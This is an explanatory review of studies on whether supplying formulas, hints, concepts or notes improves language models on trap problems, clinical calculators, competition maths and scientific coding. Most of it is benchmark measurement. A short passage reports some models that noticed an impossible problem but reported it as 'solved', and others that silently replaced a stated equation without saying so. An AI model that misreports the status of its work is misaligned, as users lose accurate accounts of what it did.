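The idea of a trap also comes from the earlier benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench. A trap changes one condition in a textbook problem so that the original method no longer works. In one such problem, two balls roll towards each other on a frictionless surface, and the Earth's rotation pushes each slightly sideways. The question is how slowly they must travel to just miss each other. If the balls start far apart compared with their size, one can assume they meet halfway and their paths bend only slightly. The speed is then fS²/4d, where S is the distance between their centres, d is their diameter and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. In the trap, the balls are 4 cm wide and their centres are only 8 cm apart, so the exact formula, f(S² − d²)/4d, gives a speed a quarter lower. Of 27 attempts by nine configurations, 18 gave the simple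 formula's answer and only five were right.

Most traps are easier than this for strong models. In their later paper, Ran and colleagues used 46 traps in which the solver has to notice that the usual method fails. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both with thinking on, solved 98.6% and 97.1% of them. The table lists the trap scores next to the gap between inside and outside accuracy on the templates.

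| Model | Thinking | Traps solved | Original problems solved | Inside minus outside on the templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | On | 98.6% | 92.8% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 97.1% | 91.3% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 93.9% | 89.5% | 12.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 78.3% | 79.0% | 12.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 71.1% | 77.2% | 27.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 56.5% | 69.6% | 26.5 points |
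| Qwen3-8B | On | 28.9% | 54.4% | 53.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 8.8% | 27.2% | 31.3 points |

Gemma and Qwen3-8B attempted only 38 of the 46 traps. The template gaps for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek come from a later run with a few reworded problems, so DeepSeek's gap differs slightly from the 27.6 points above.

The scores of 97 to 99% and the gaps of 13 to 57 points come from different models on different problems, so they don't conflict. Nobody ran GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek on the templates with thinking on. The best indication of how they might do is Gemma 4 31B, which was tested on both the traps and the templates with thinking on. It solved 94% of its traps and still lost about 13 points on the templates. GPT-5.5 without thinking did almost as well on the traps as on the original problems, yet it lost 12 points on the templates. A high trap score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has no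 gap on the templates.

How the traps were made also favours strong models. The benchmark's original set has 67 traps, and Ran and colleagues included one only if a frontier model, reasoning carefully, could find the answer. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of them. The benchmark paper acknowledges that this raises the top models' scores. If the 46 traps passed the same filter, it would help explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, with thinking on, did better on the traps than on the unaltered problems. But the filter cannot explain why thinking raised DeepSeek's score by 41 points, since that comparison used the same 46 traps.

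Thinking helps smaller models too, even when it widens the gap between their scores on the original problems and on the traps. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's score on the traps rose from 8.8 to 28.9%. Its score on the original problems rose by more points, so its gap on the templates grew from 31 to 53 points.

On a separate set of 54 traps, changes that made the usual method invalid lowered accuracy by 12.7 points more (4.4 to 21.3) than changes to a geometric detail that left the method valid. This shows that altered conditions reduce accuracy beyond the effect of changing the text.

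### When noticing is the whole task

On an outside problem, a solver that notices the trouble still has to find another formula. Other researchers have built matched problems in which noticing the trouble is most or all of what the solver has to do.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, altered puzzles and school problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Their set, RoR-Bench, has 158 such pairs in text form. The leading models of early 2025 did badly on the altered problems. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of the originals and 30% of the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 86% and 23%. Yan and colleagues chose originals that strong models could already solve, which makes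 the drop look somewhat larger. They used GPT-4o to mark the answers.

To test whether the models had mistaken the changes for typos, Yan and colleagues added a "Forced Correct" prompt, in which they guarantee that the problem contains no mistakes and ask the model to "strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem". On average, this recovered about 5 of the 52 points lost. On the altered problems, o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro each gained 11 points, while Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo-S lost 2. But Gemini's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict under this prompt. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, models would dispute the meaning of "fair" and give no clear answer.

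The prompt is closer to a general reminder than to a warning, because nothing in it indicates that the usual method fails or that anything has changed. For the 32 text problems that have no solution, a guarantee that the problem is correct may even mislead the model. Adding an example worked better. Unaided, GPT-4.5 recognised 13% of these problems as unsolvable. It recognised 31% with the Forced Correct prompt and 58% when the prompt also included another unsolvable problem with its answer.

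Newer models notice impossible problems much more often. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and a version with a changed value or assumption that made it impossible. The models could report a problem as "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't mention that some were flawed. GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible versions. Of two older Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Sonnet 5 rejected three.

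Some of the failures resemble DeepSeek's use of formulas it had rejected. Three other recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in 90. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it then answered a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. Eight of the 12 concern a beam on a bed that can push but not pull. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version, a gauge supposedly showed it moving down. The models typically pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge and calculated the lift correctly. Noticing the flaw did change their calculation, and only the reported status was wrong. Opus 4.8 was closer to DeepSeek. It stated the flaw in eight of its failures, and in five of those it still gave numbers for an impossible situation.

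Warnings worked far better here than on the atmospheric problems. When Yang and Wang told five Anthropic models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data, the models rejected 43 of 45 flawed problems. Just offering "flawed" as a status, with room to name the defect and give a reason, had a similar effect, raising Opus 4.8's rejections from 9 to 30 out of 30 and Opus 5's from 12 to 30. But with that status available, Opus 4.8 solved only 19 of the valid problems, down from 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25, down from 29.

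Opus 5's starting figure of 12 is uncertain, because the model had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its answers vary that much. But the new status raised rejections sharply for three of the four models they tested, so a chance result for one of them wouldn't undo the finding.

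The difference from the atmospheric problems makes sense because, after a warning, a model needs only the mechanics it would use on a valid beam problem to reject an impossible one, whereas correcting the forcing for doubled carbon dioxide takes a formula that neither the problem nor the warning contains.

### Absent or out of reach

The four versions in Ran and colleagues' experiment narrow down where a solution fails. If a model passes the inside version and fails the outside one, it may have failed at noticing, recall or commitment, or the calculation may be harder. The formula hint mostly rules out the calculation, because models that receive it do about as well as on inside problems. The warning tells the model what to notice but recovers little, so most of the failures must involve recall or commitment. The formula hint helps with both at once, whereas the handbook provides the right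 formula without singling it out.

None of these comparisons can distinguish a model that never learned the logarithmic rule from one that learned it but cannot retrieve it, because both could have the same scores on all four versions.

Repeated sampling doesn't fully settle whether a failure reflects capability or elicitation either. Ran and colleagues drew 1,280 answers to the outside carbon dioxide problems from Qwen3.5-9B, and every one was wrong. Yet the model later learned to solve them through training in which the only feedback was whether its answers were right.

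## Benchmarks that supply concepts and formulas, correct or misleading

Stating the right formula recovered most of the lost accuracy on the atmospheric problems. In other fields, the effects of the same kind of help have ranged from a 50-point gain to a small loss. It helps most in medicine, where a solver who doesn't remember a formula exactly is unlikely to derive it.

### Clinical calculators

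Doctors use standard equations and scoring rules to turn a patient's measurements into a single number, such as an estimate of kidney function. MedCalc-Bench tests language models on 55 of these equations and rules. Each question consists of a patient note and a request for one result. An answer from an equation must come within 5% of the reference value, and an answer from a scoring rule must match it exactly.

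Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, added each calculator's specification to the prompt, which gave the model the formula or scoring table and the definitions and units of the inputs. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on the 1,100 test questions. The best previous result from reinforcement learning was 74%, though on an older version of the questions. Detailed guidance on reading the patient note and working step by step added only 0.5 points, or six questions.

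A specification leaves the reading of the note to the model. One calculator estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine).

One note describes a 51-year-old man weighing 49 kg. His creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The benchmark's answer uses the emergency value, giving 89 × 49/144 = 30.3 mL per minute. GLM-4.7, a related model, used the outpatient value, which doubles the result even though the formula is right.

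Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, and concludes that the benchmark "predominantly measures formula memorization and arithmetic precision rather than clinical reasoning". The gain is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Both GLM models could run Python, and GLM-4.6V may have used it for some of the arithmetic even without a specification. GLM-4.7, which ran in different software, started much lower. On a sample of 275 questions, its score rose by nearly 50 points with the specification, from 36.0% to 85.5%.

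Besides helping with recall, a specification tells the model which version of a calculator to use. Several calculators have more than one valid version, such as the 2009 and 2021 editions of a common kidney equation. A model that remembers the older edition perfectly will fail a question that expects the newer one, much as GPT-4 may have failed on focal distance by following a different convention. The prompt with the specification also required the model to list every input with its unit before answering, which the original prompt did not.

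The benchmark contained over 20 errors. A misspelled name in the code for one disease index gave every patient with liver disease zero points for that condition. In the 2021 kidney equation, the code used a coefficient of 0.7 for men instead of 0.9. This makes the result 26% too low for a man with creatinine above 0.9, because the result is proportional to the coefficient raised to the power 1.2. Krohn-Grimberghe graded against corrected code where applicable, but the prompts used the benchmark's original specifications, so a model could lose a point for following a faulty specification correctly.

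OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with search and tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong when given both the specification and the guidance. GPT-5.2's total would be 94.7% if it also solved every question GLM-4.6V solved. Krohn-Grimberghe traced 19 of the other 58 failures to the benchmark and judged ten too ambiguous to settle.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues later measured recall more directly in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026). They used a corrected release of the benchmark and had GPT-5.5 write one Python program per calculator. They then ran the programs on the correct inputs, so GPT-5.5 didn't have to read the notes or do the arithmetic. It got 74.5% of the cases right without web search or a chance to repair its programs, and 94.9% with both.

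So a strong model of 2026 still had the wrong rule or convention for about a quarter of the cases. But a single faulty program can fail every case for its calculator, typically 20, so the model may have gotten only a small number of formulas wrong. The repair step also let GPT-5.5 compare its results with eight solved examples per calculator, which would reveal the benchmark's rounding and date conventions as well as any medical mistake. Zhong and colleagues did not test search and repair separately.

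Their complete system, in which a smaller model reads the notes, scored 86.7%. They cite almost the same score, 86.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a Python interpreter but apparently no specifications. If it had none, Sonnet must have recalled most of the formulas itself.

Of the complete system's 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a misread note. In one case, the patient had diabetes and high blood pressure and was taking atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. High cholesterol would have been a third risk factor, and three risk factors earn two points instead of one. The smaller model did not infer high cholesterol from the drug, so the score came out as 4 instead of 5. That inference requires clinical reasoning that the scoring rule does not supply. The 80 errors involving misread notes make up 7% of all test cases, somewhat more than the 3 to 5 percentage points that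 Krohn-Grimberghe assigns to this part of the task, though the model reading the notes was small.

### Competition problems and the missing idea

A formula is less useful to a solver who already knows it. In *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) tested ten models on 270 problems from a well-known training book for high school mathematics competitions. For each problem, they listed the general facts it needs, which they call concepts, and the tricks specific to it. A typical concept is x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), and a typical trick is "Add 1 to both sides." They use the word "hint" only for the tricks.

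One problem asks for the smallest value of

√((a+c)(b+d)) − √(ab) − √(cd) − 1

when a, b, c and d are not negative. The trick is to compare the first root with the sum of the other two by squaring both. The squares are ab + ad + bc + cd and ab + cd + 2√(abcd). After cancelling ab + cd, what remains is ad + bc against 2√(abcd). One of the listed concepts is that x + y is never less than 2√(xy), and with x = ad and y = bc it settles the matter. The first root is at least as large as the sum of the others, so the smallest value is −1.

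That inequality is in every textbook on the subject, and a language model has almost certainly met it. But nothing in the problem resembles it until someone squares both sides. The results for two OpenAI models fit this picture:

| Added to the problem | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| Concepts | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Tricks | 62.2% | 51.9% |
| Concepts and tricks | 65.9% | 53.0% |
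| Misleading concepts | 51.9% | 39.3% |
| Misleading concepts and tricks | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Two-thirds of a worked solution | 67.0% | 65.6% |

Concepts alone changed either score by three problems out of 270, which is well within chance. GPT-4 gained ten points from the tricks, and GPT-4 Turbo did nearly as well with concepts and tricks together as with two-thirds of a worked solution. The weaker models mostly gained little from the tricks; being told an idea helps only if the solver can carry it out.

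To create misleading concepts, Mao and colleagues replaced each useful concept with a random one from the same branch of mathematics, so the model received true statements that didn't fit the problem. GPT-4 Turbo lost six points with these concepts, and seven when Mao and colleagues gave it only the name of a useful concept and had it state the concept itself in a separate turn before solving the problem. Since help with the right concept could lower the score as much as a wrong concept, some of the loss probably came from distraction rather than from applying the wrong fact. Mao and colleagues suggest that even useful concepts can conflict with the approach a model would otherwise have taken.

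These scores count only final answers, which a model can get right without valid reasoning. In the problem above, setting all four letters to 1 gives −1 but doesn't prove that nothing smaller is possible. Always guessing the most common answer of each type would score 33%. Mao and colleagues therefore read each model's full solutions to a quarter of the problems. With concepts and tricks, GPT-4 Turbo's share of fully correct solutions doubled from 22.4% to 44.8% (15 to 30 of 67 problems). GPT-4's share rose from 17.6% to 33.8% even though its final answers got slightly worse, so the final-answer scores alone would have missed the improvement.

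All these models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the contrast with medicine still explains when a formula helps. A clinical question usually names the calculator, so the model knows which approach to use but must still recall the exact formula. In a competition problem, the facts are common knowledge and the model has to find the approach. When a model misapplies a formula, it can have trouble with both recalling the formula and finding the approach.

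### Picking the formula out

In practice a model often gets its formulas from a search, which also returns some it doesn't need. For *FormulaReasoning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 5,420 questions from Chinese junior high school physics exams and a database of the 272 formulas those questions use. They trained a search program to return five formulas for each question, and its results included 97.7% of the formulas needed.

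Adding the five formulas raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 42.0% to 53.0% on 421 test questions. GLM-4-flash fell from 71.5% to 70.6%, a difference of four questions. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant formulas. The questions take 2.4 steps on average, so about half of each list must have been unnecessary. But the formulas may not have helped GLM-4-flash because it had already learned school physics. The experiment did not include a version with only the needed formulas, which would distinguish the two explanations.

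Qwen2.5-7B, too, had difficulties besides missing formulas. Showing it five worked examples drawn at random from other questions raised its score to 59.6%, more than the retrieved formulas did. When Li and colleagues sorted 50 errors by the older GPT-3.5-turbo, 38% came from wrong or missing formulas and 62% from mistakes in arithmetic or units, so even a perfect list of formulas would have left most of the errors in place.

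The handbook experiment, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash had to find the right formula among 60, had the missing comparison with a single stated formula. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, built a whole benchmark around comparisons of this kind. Doctoral students wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and listed every concept needed to answer each one. Fourteen models then answered the questions in four conditions:

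| What the model receives | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 55.9% | 65.8% | 49.3% |
| The question and the needed concepts | 75.4% | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| The question and relevant papers | 62.9% | 71.4% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus papers on the topic that don't help | 51.2% | 71.1% | 40.0% |

The gap between the first two rows, which Ying and colleagues call knowledge loss, averages 19.5 points. Models lost 12.5 points when they had to find the concepts in papers themselves, and another 11.7 when useless papers were mixed in. Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of papers than with none, and GPT-5.2 was one of the two exceptions. With the concepts in the prompt, 24.6% of answers were still wrong, which is the closest thing here to a measure of faulty reasoning.

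Ying and colleagues' choice of questions affects these numbers. They kept a question only if a test model failed it three times without the concepts, then succeeded at least once and failed at least once in three attempts with them. This builds in both a gain from the concepts and some failure despite them. The 19.5 points measure how much the concepts matter on questions chosen because the concepts helped, not how often models lack knowledge in general.

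Truncation may also explain some of the loss with papers. Because some models couldn't take in all the text, Ying and colleagues cut the middle out of anything longer than a set limit, by default 30,000 characters, and many theoretical papers are longer than that. If the missing middle contained the concept, the model could not have found it, and if the limit applied to all the papers together, adding useless ones would have pushed useful text out.

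Models did not always use a concept supplied in the prompt. Ying and colleagues had another model label the errors of five of the 14 models. When the concepts were supplied, it labeled an average of 9.2 missing core concepts, 8.4 cases of faulty reasoning and 3.8 misused concepts per model. By these counts, the models left out a supplied concept at least as often as they reasoned badly with one, although Ying and colleagues describe the remaining failures as mostly procedural.

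### Background notes that repeat the question

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns research code from several sciences into 80 programming problems with 338 smaller parts. Scientists wrote background notes explaining the theory behind the parts that needed it, and these notes can mix formulas, tricks and reminders. A model can attempt the problems with or without the notes, and it solves a full problem only if every part is correct.

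Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model Tian and colleagues tested, solved 26.0% of the parts without the notes and 35.4% with them. It solved three of the 65 full test problems (4.6%) without the notes and eight (12.3%) with them. Tian and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that the models lacked scientific knowledge and reasoning ability. They thought the version with notes mainly tests coding and following instructions.

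Faults in the benchmark made models look much worse than they were. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, found 263 defects in the test problems, 192 of which caused correct solutions to fail. The most common scientific defect was an unstated convention. The reference answer depended on a choice the question didn't specify, such as the sign of a matrix column. After the corrections, GPT-5.5 with the notes solved 90.6% of full problems, up from 20.3%.

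| Model | Full problems without notes | Full problems with notes | Parts without notes | Parts with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 90.6% | 82.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.6% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.8% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 78.1% | 68.1% | 90.2% |

The notes still matter a good deal. Unstated conventions are unlikely to explain this, because the corrected questions state the conventions that grading requires. To find out what the notes supply, Hu and colleagues examined 31 parts that at least two of the first three models in the table failed without the notes and passed with them.

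Some of the notes supply a fact. In a problem about light that bounces straight back from a layered material, the models used k for the momentum transfer, but a photon that arrives with momentum k and leaves with −k transfers 2k. Other notes supply a derivation. For a row of tiny particles held in place by light, they give the theory step by step. Without the notes, the three models wrote incompatible versions, each mostly right but with a different error. Opus left out the stiffness of the optical trap, GPT-5.5 left out a shift in the particles' frequencies, and Gemini counted the trap's stiffness twice.

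In another problem, the notes only repeat equations already given in the prompt. The problem concerns a numerical method for solving equations on a mesh, and it explicitly states a non-standard form of the equations. Without the notes, all three models replaced this form with the textbook one and did not mention the change. With the notes, which repeat the stated equations just before the model has to write the code, the models kept to the stated form. The formula hint therefore cannot have filled a gap in the models' knowledge. The models had failed to use the equations they were given, much as DeepSeek used formulas it had rejected.

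Hu and colleagues regard the losses without notes as knowledge gaps, partly because the weaker DeepSeek models lose more. That explanation fits the photon case, but not the mesh problem or the cases where a model chose the right method and made a bookkeeping error, such as halving a step that was already half a step. In those cases, they say, the notes act as a check on the code. They don't report how many of the 31 parts involve each kind of failure. Most scores come from single runs, so a few parts may have passed with the notes by luck.

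### Wrong and irrelevant hints

All of these gains are measured by comparing a helpful text with no text. A model could improve on that comparison without checking whether the text is correct, by putting the problem's numbers into whatever formula the prompt contains. Experimenters can test for this by giving it misleading hints.

In *Give me a hint*, Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 700 competition problems, using correct, wrong and random hints. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a correct hint for each problem. The researchers made the wrong hints by introducing errors into the correct ones, for instance by changing signs or reordering steps. For the random hints, they used hints written for unrelated problems.

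| Models | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint | Random hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 53.6% | 56.2% | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash | 66.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 69.3% |
| Trained for mathematics | 61.8% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 54.7% | 56.0% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| Base models | 53.9% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 28.7% |

Wrong and random hints each lowered scores by about seven points on average, which suggests that any unsuitable text hurts. But the effects differed between groups of models. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, lost 25 points with random hints and five with wrong ones. A wrong hint made by flipping a sign is still about the right problem and may name the right method, so it can be less confusing than a hint about something else.

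For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, the strongest models in the test, only wrong hints reduced accuracy. Compared with no hint, accuracy was 2.4 points higher with a random hint and 5.0 points higher with a correct one. The correct hint's advantage over a random one was therefore 2.6 points, so about half of its gain may have had nothing to do with its content. Differences this small could be chance, but without the random hints there would be no reason to doubt that the content produced the whole gain.

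A more recent paper, *Unspoken Hints* (2025), covers part of the question. It compares how GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash do on mathematics problems with no hint, a correct hint and an incorrect hint. The incorrect hints are false answers, made by multiplying the true answer by a random factor and adding a random whole number. In the car problem, such a hint could be 71 km/h. This tests whether a model accepts a stated answer rather than whether it can use a formula, because the model can copy the answer without doing any mathematics.

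Intermediate results are closer to formulas, since the model has to build on them. *H²R* (2026) used problems with three linked questions and supplied answers to the earlier ones. Across eight models, the correct answer to the first question raised accuracy on the last by 5.5 points, and the correct answer to the second by 8.0. Solutions to both helped more than either answer alone, even when they contained mistakes, but the mistakes could carry over into the final answer. *HintMR* (2026) describes a case in which a small reasoning model received a poor first hint and still reached the right answer with help from better hints later. One case can't show whether the model rejected the poor hint or the later hints outweighed it.

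A model can depend on hints even when correct ones don't help it. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested this with judgments about pictures rather than mathematics. Its hints restated which object played which role in the question, either correctly or with the roles swapped. Correct hints changed accuracy by −1.4 points for Qwen3 (−4.0 to 1.2) and by +0.9 for GPT-4.1-mini (−1.2 to 3.1), so neither model seemed to need them. Swapped hints lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 10.6 points (6.8 to 14.8) but GPT-4.1-mini's by only 2.3, which could be chance. Testing only correct hints would have missed how much Qwen3 relied on the text.

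None of these four experiments gave a reasoning model a wrong formula for a problem it could otherwise solve. The car problem shows what such a test could find. Suppose a model answers 50 without help, and an experimenter adds the formula for the harmonic mean, the geometric mean (√(v1·v2)), or the area of a circle.

| How the model treats the added text | Harmonic mean (correct) | Geometric mean (wrong) | Area of a circle (irrelevant) |
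|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Uses any formula that accepts two speeds | 48 | 49 | 50 |
| Checks the formula and uses it only if it holds | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Thinks again whenever the prompt contains extra text | 48 | 48 | 48 |

The correct formula leads to 48 in three of the four rows, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model follows any formula it is given, evaluates the formula first, or only needed a second look at the problem. The wrong formula identifies the model that follows any formula, because that model answers 49. The irrelevant formula identifies the model that only needed a second look. That model already had the right method, so the irrelevant formula is also useful evidence about elicitation.

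Accuracy can't show whether a model followed a wrong hint on a problem it already fails, because its answers with and without the hint, such as 49 and 50, are both wrong. The falls in Agrawal and colleagues' table can therefore come only from problems that the models would otherwise have solved. To detect whether models follow wrong hints on the other problems, an experimenter has to count the answers that match the wrong formula's value, as Ran and colleagues did with the standard formula.

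A hint that gives the harmonic mean formula is wrong on the inside version of the problem, where the car spends equal times at the two speeds and the correct answer is 50. The same sentence can therefore serve as a correct hint on one version and a wrong hint on the other, so a difference in wording cannot explain the result. A model that answers 48 to both is following the formula without checking its validity condition.

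A model that follows a wrong formula may be doing what the prompt asked. Krohn-Grimberghe's prompt called the calculator specification "authoritative", so a model that silently replaced a coefficient would have disobeyed instructions, even if it remembered the right value. Because some specifications contained mistakes, the study accidentally tested models with wrong formulas, but Krohn-Grimberghe did not count how often the models copied the mistakes.

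## Whether a prompt fix carries over to other problems

A hint that fixes the car problem may not help if it is left in the prompt for every later question. Its effect on other problems is called transfer. Transfer can be negative, because the hint can cause errors on problems the model would otherwise get right.

### Degrees of transfer

The new problems in this table differ more from the original car problem with each row.

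| What changes | Example | Quick answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers | Out at 30 km/h, back over the same road at 70 | 50 km/h | 42 km/h |
| The wording | A van delivers a parcel at 60 km/h and comes home the same way at 40 | 50 km/h | 48 km/h |
| The setting, with the same rule | €12 spent on apples at €2 a kilo and €12 at €3 | €2.50 a kilo | €2.40 a kilo |
| The rule, within the same family | An investment gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next | 0% a year | −13.4% a year |
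| The whole class of problem | Diluting 10 litres of 30% acid to 20% | 3.3 litres of water | 5 litres |

To test transfer at any of these degrees, a researcher would settle the wording of the hint before seeing the test problems, then sample many answers to each problem with the hint, with no hint, and with an unrelated sentence of the same length. The test set needs inside problems as well as outside ones, because a hint can only do harm on problems the model already solves. The researcher would count answers that become right separately from answers that become wrong, since a small net gain can result from many changes in both directions.

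*COUNTERMEM* (2026) uses a similar design to study the corrections that agents (models that carry out tasks through software) store from earlier tasks. It has four transfer conditions with 60 pairs of tasks each. In the condition where the paired tasks are most alike, a correction from one database query might help with a new query to the same database. The paper counts a stored correction as harmful only if acting on it made the result worse, because a task can fail for other reasons.

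Changing the units can also change which mean is correct. A car that gets 20 km per litre on the way out and 10 on the way back averages 13.3 km per litre, which is the harmonic mean. In litres per 100 km, the figures are 5 and 10, and their plain average of 7.5 is correct because distance is now in the denominator. A hint to use the harmonic mean over equal distances would therefore fix the answer in km per litre but produce a wrong one in litres per 100 km.

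### A rule that fixes one trip and breaks another

The hint "Use the harmonic mean for speeds" corrects the answer for the round trip but still gives 48 for the equal-time trip, where the answer is 50. The hint "Divide total distance by total time" gives the right answer for both.

Adding the condition "when the distances are equal" stops the model from misapplying the rule but doesn't help with other trips. For example, the conditional rule doesn't cover a car that drives 120 km at 60 km/h and then 40 km at 40 km/h. The general principle of dividing total distance by total time still gives the average speed, which is 160 km over three hours, or 53.3 km/h.

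The harm from the narrow rule depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model always uses the plain average when unaided, follows the narrow rule blindly, and applies the general principle correctly 90% of the time. On round trips alone, the narrow rule scores 100% and the principle 90%, so someone who tested only on round trips would choose the narrow rule. But if only a fifth of the questions are round trips and the rest involve equal times at each speed, the narrow rule cuts the model's score from 80% to 20%, while the principle raises it to 90%.

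The general principle leaves more work to the model than the rule does, and a version that also covers apples ("divide the total of what is above the 'per' by the total of what is below it") leaves still more. An instruction to check whether the formula holds leaves the most and fits any problem, but Ran and colleagues' judge-first prompts of that kind had little effect.

A narrow hint doesn't always cause errors on problems where the simpler rule works. The logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide nearly matches the linear rule for small increases, so a hint to use it does no harm on those problems. A hint to use the harmonic mean is riskier, because the harmonic mean equals the plain average only when the two speeds are the same.

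### Principles learned from mistakes

*In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) describes LEAP, a method in which models write their own reusable hints. It starts with solved examples, usually three. The model attempts each one 15 times, compares its wrong answers with the correct one, and writes principles for avoiding such mistakes. The same principles stay in the prompt for every test question.

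In one example, a model calculated the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3 as 2 instead of −2, then wrote a principle restating what a logarithm is. The fix carried over to a question with new numbers. When asked for the logarithm of 125√5 to base √5, the model answered 7/2 without the principle and 7, which is correct, with it.

The average gains in mathematics were small. GPT-4 rose from 93.6% to 94.2% on school word problems and from 63.5% to 64.5% on competition problems, which could be due to chance. One published principle for the competition set lists the powers of the imaginary number i, so it can help with only a few problems. The largest gain was on numerical questions about short passages, where GPT-4 rose from 72.1% to 79.6%. A published principle for that set is to round only at the end, which could matter in any calculation.

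Some models did worse when given principles. GPT-4-turbo fell from 83.4% to 80.0% on the passage questions with a condensed list, and Google's Gemini Pro lost up to 4.6 points on questions that combine several facts. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues judged that Gemini Pro's principles were correct but too focused on the examples they came from. They found no pattern in whether detailed or condensed principles worked better, so their results don't show that general wording is always better.

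Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, did worse on both mathematics sets even with principles written by GPT-4. According to the paper, open models could write useful principles but did not follow them. The advice was in the prompt, so Llama-2 did worse because it could not apply it.

### Notes that build up over many questions

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) lets a model keep notes as it works through a test. The model stores and revises strategies, formulas and pieces of code without being told which of its answers were right. The table shows the version that also looks up similar earlier questions. The middle column shows scores with the method's instructions but no notes. This control is important because the instructions, which include advice on writing and running code, raised some scores on their own.

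| Task | Model | Plain prompt | New instructions, no notes | New instructions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| AIME problems, 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| AIME problems, 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| Physics questions | GPT-4o | 75.6% | 70.8% | 75.2% |
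| Physics questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| Engineering questions | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| Engineering questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.2% | 57.2% | 67.6% |

In the Game of 24, the solver has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) from 7, 7, 8 and 11. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a program that tries every combination, stored it and used it from then on. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 99%, while Claude never stored such a program and barely improved. Because GPT-4o wrote the program itself, its improvement is a clear elicitation gain. However, every puzzle has the same form, so the program only had to work on new numbers.

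The physics and engineering results bear more directly on formulas. Claude kept short reference guides to the principles of both subjects and gained 6 to 10 points over the same instructions without notes. GPT-4o gained nothing over the plain prompt. With the simpler version of the method, which doesn't look up earlier questions, GPT-4o's engineering score fell from 53.2% to 44.0%, a net loss of 23 out of 250 questions. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty rule in the notes can spread to similar questions, as a good one can.

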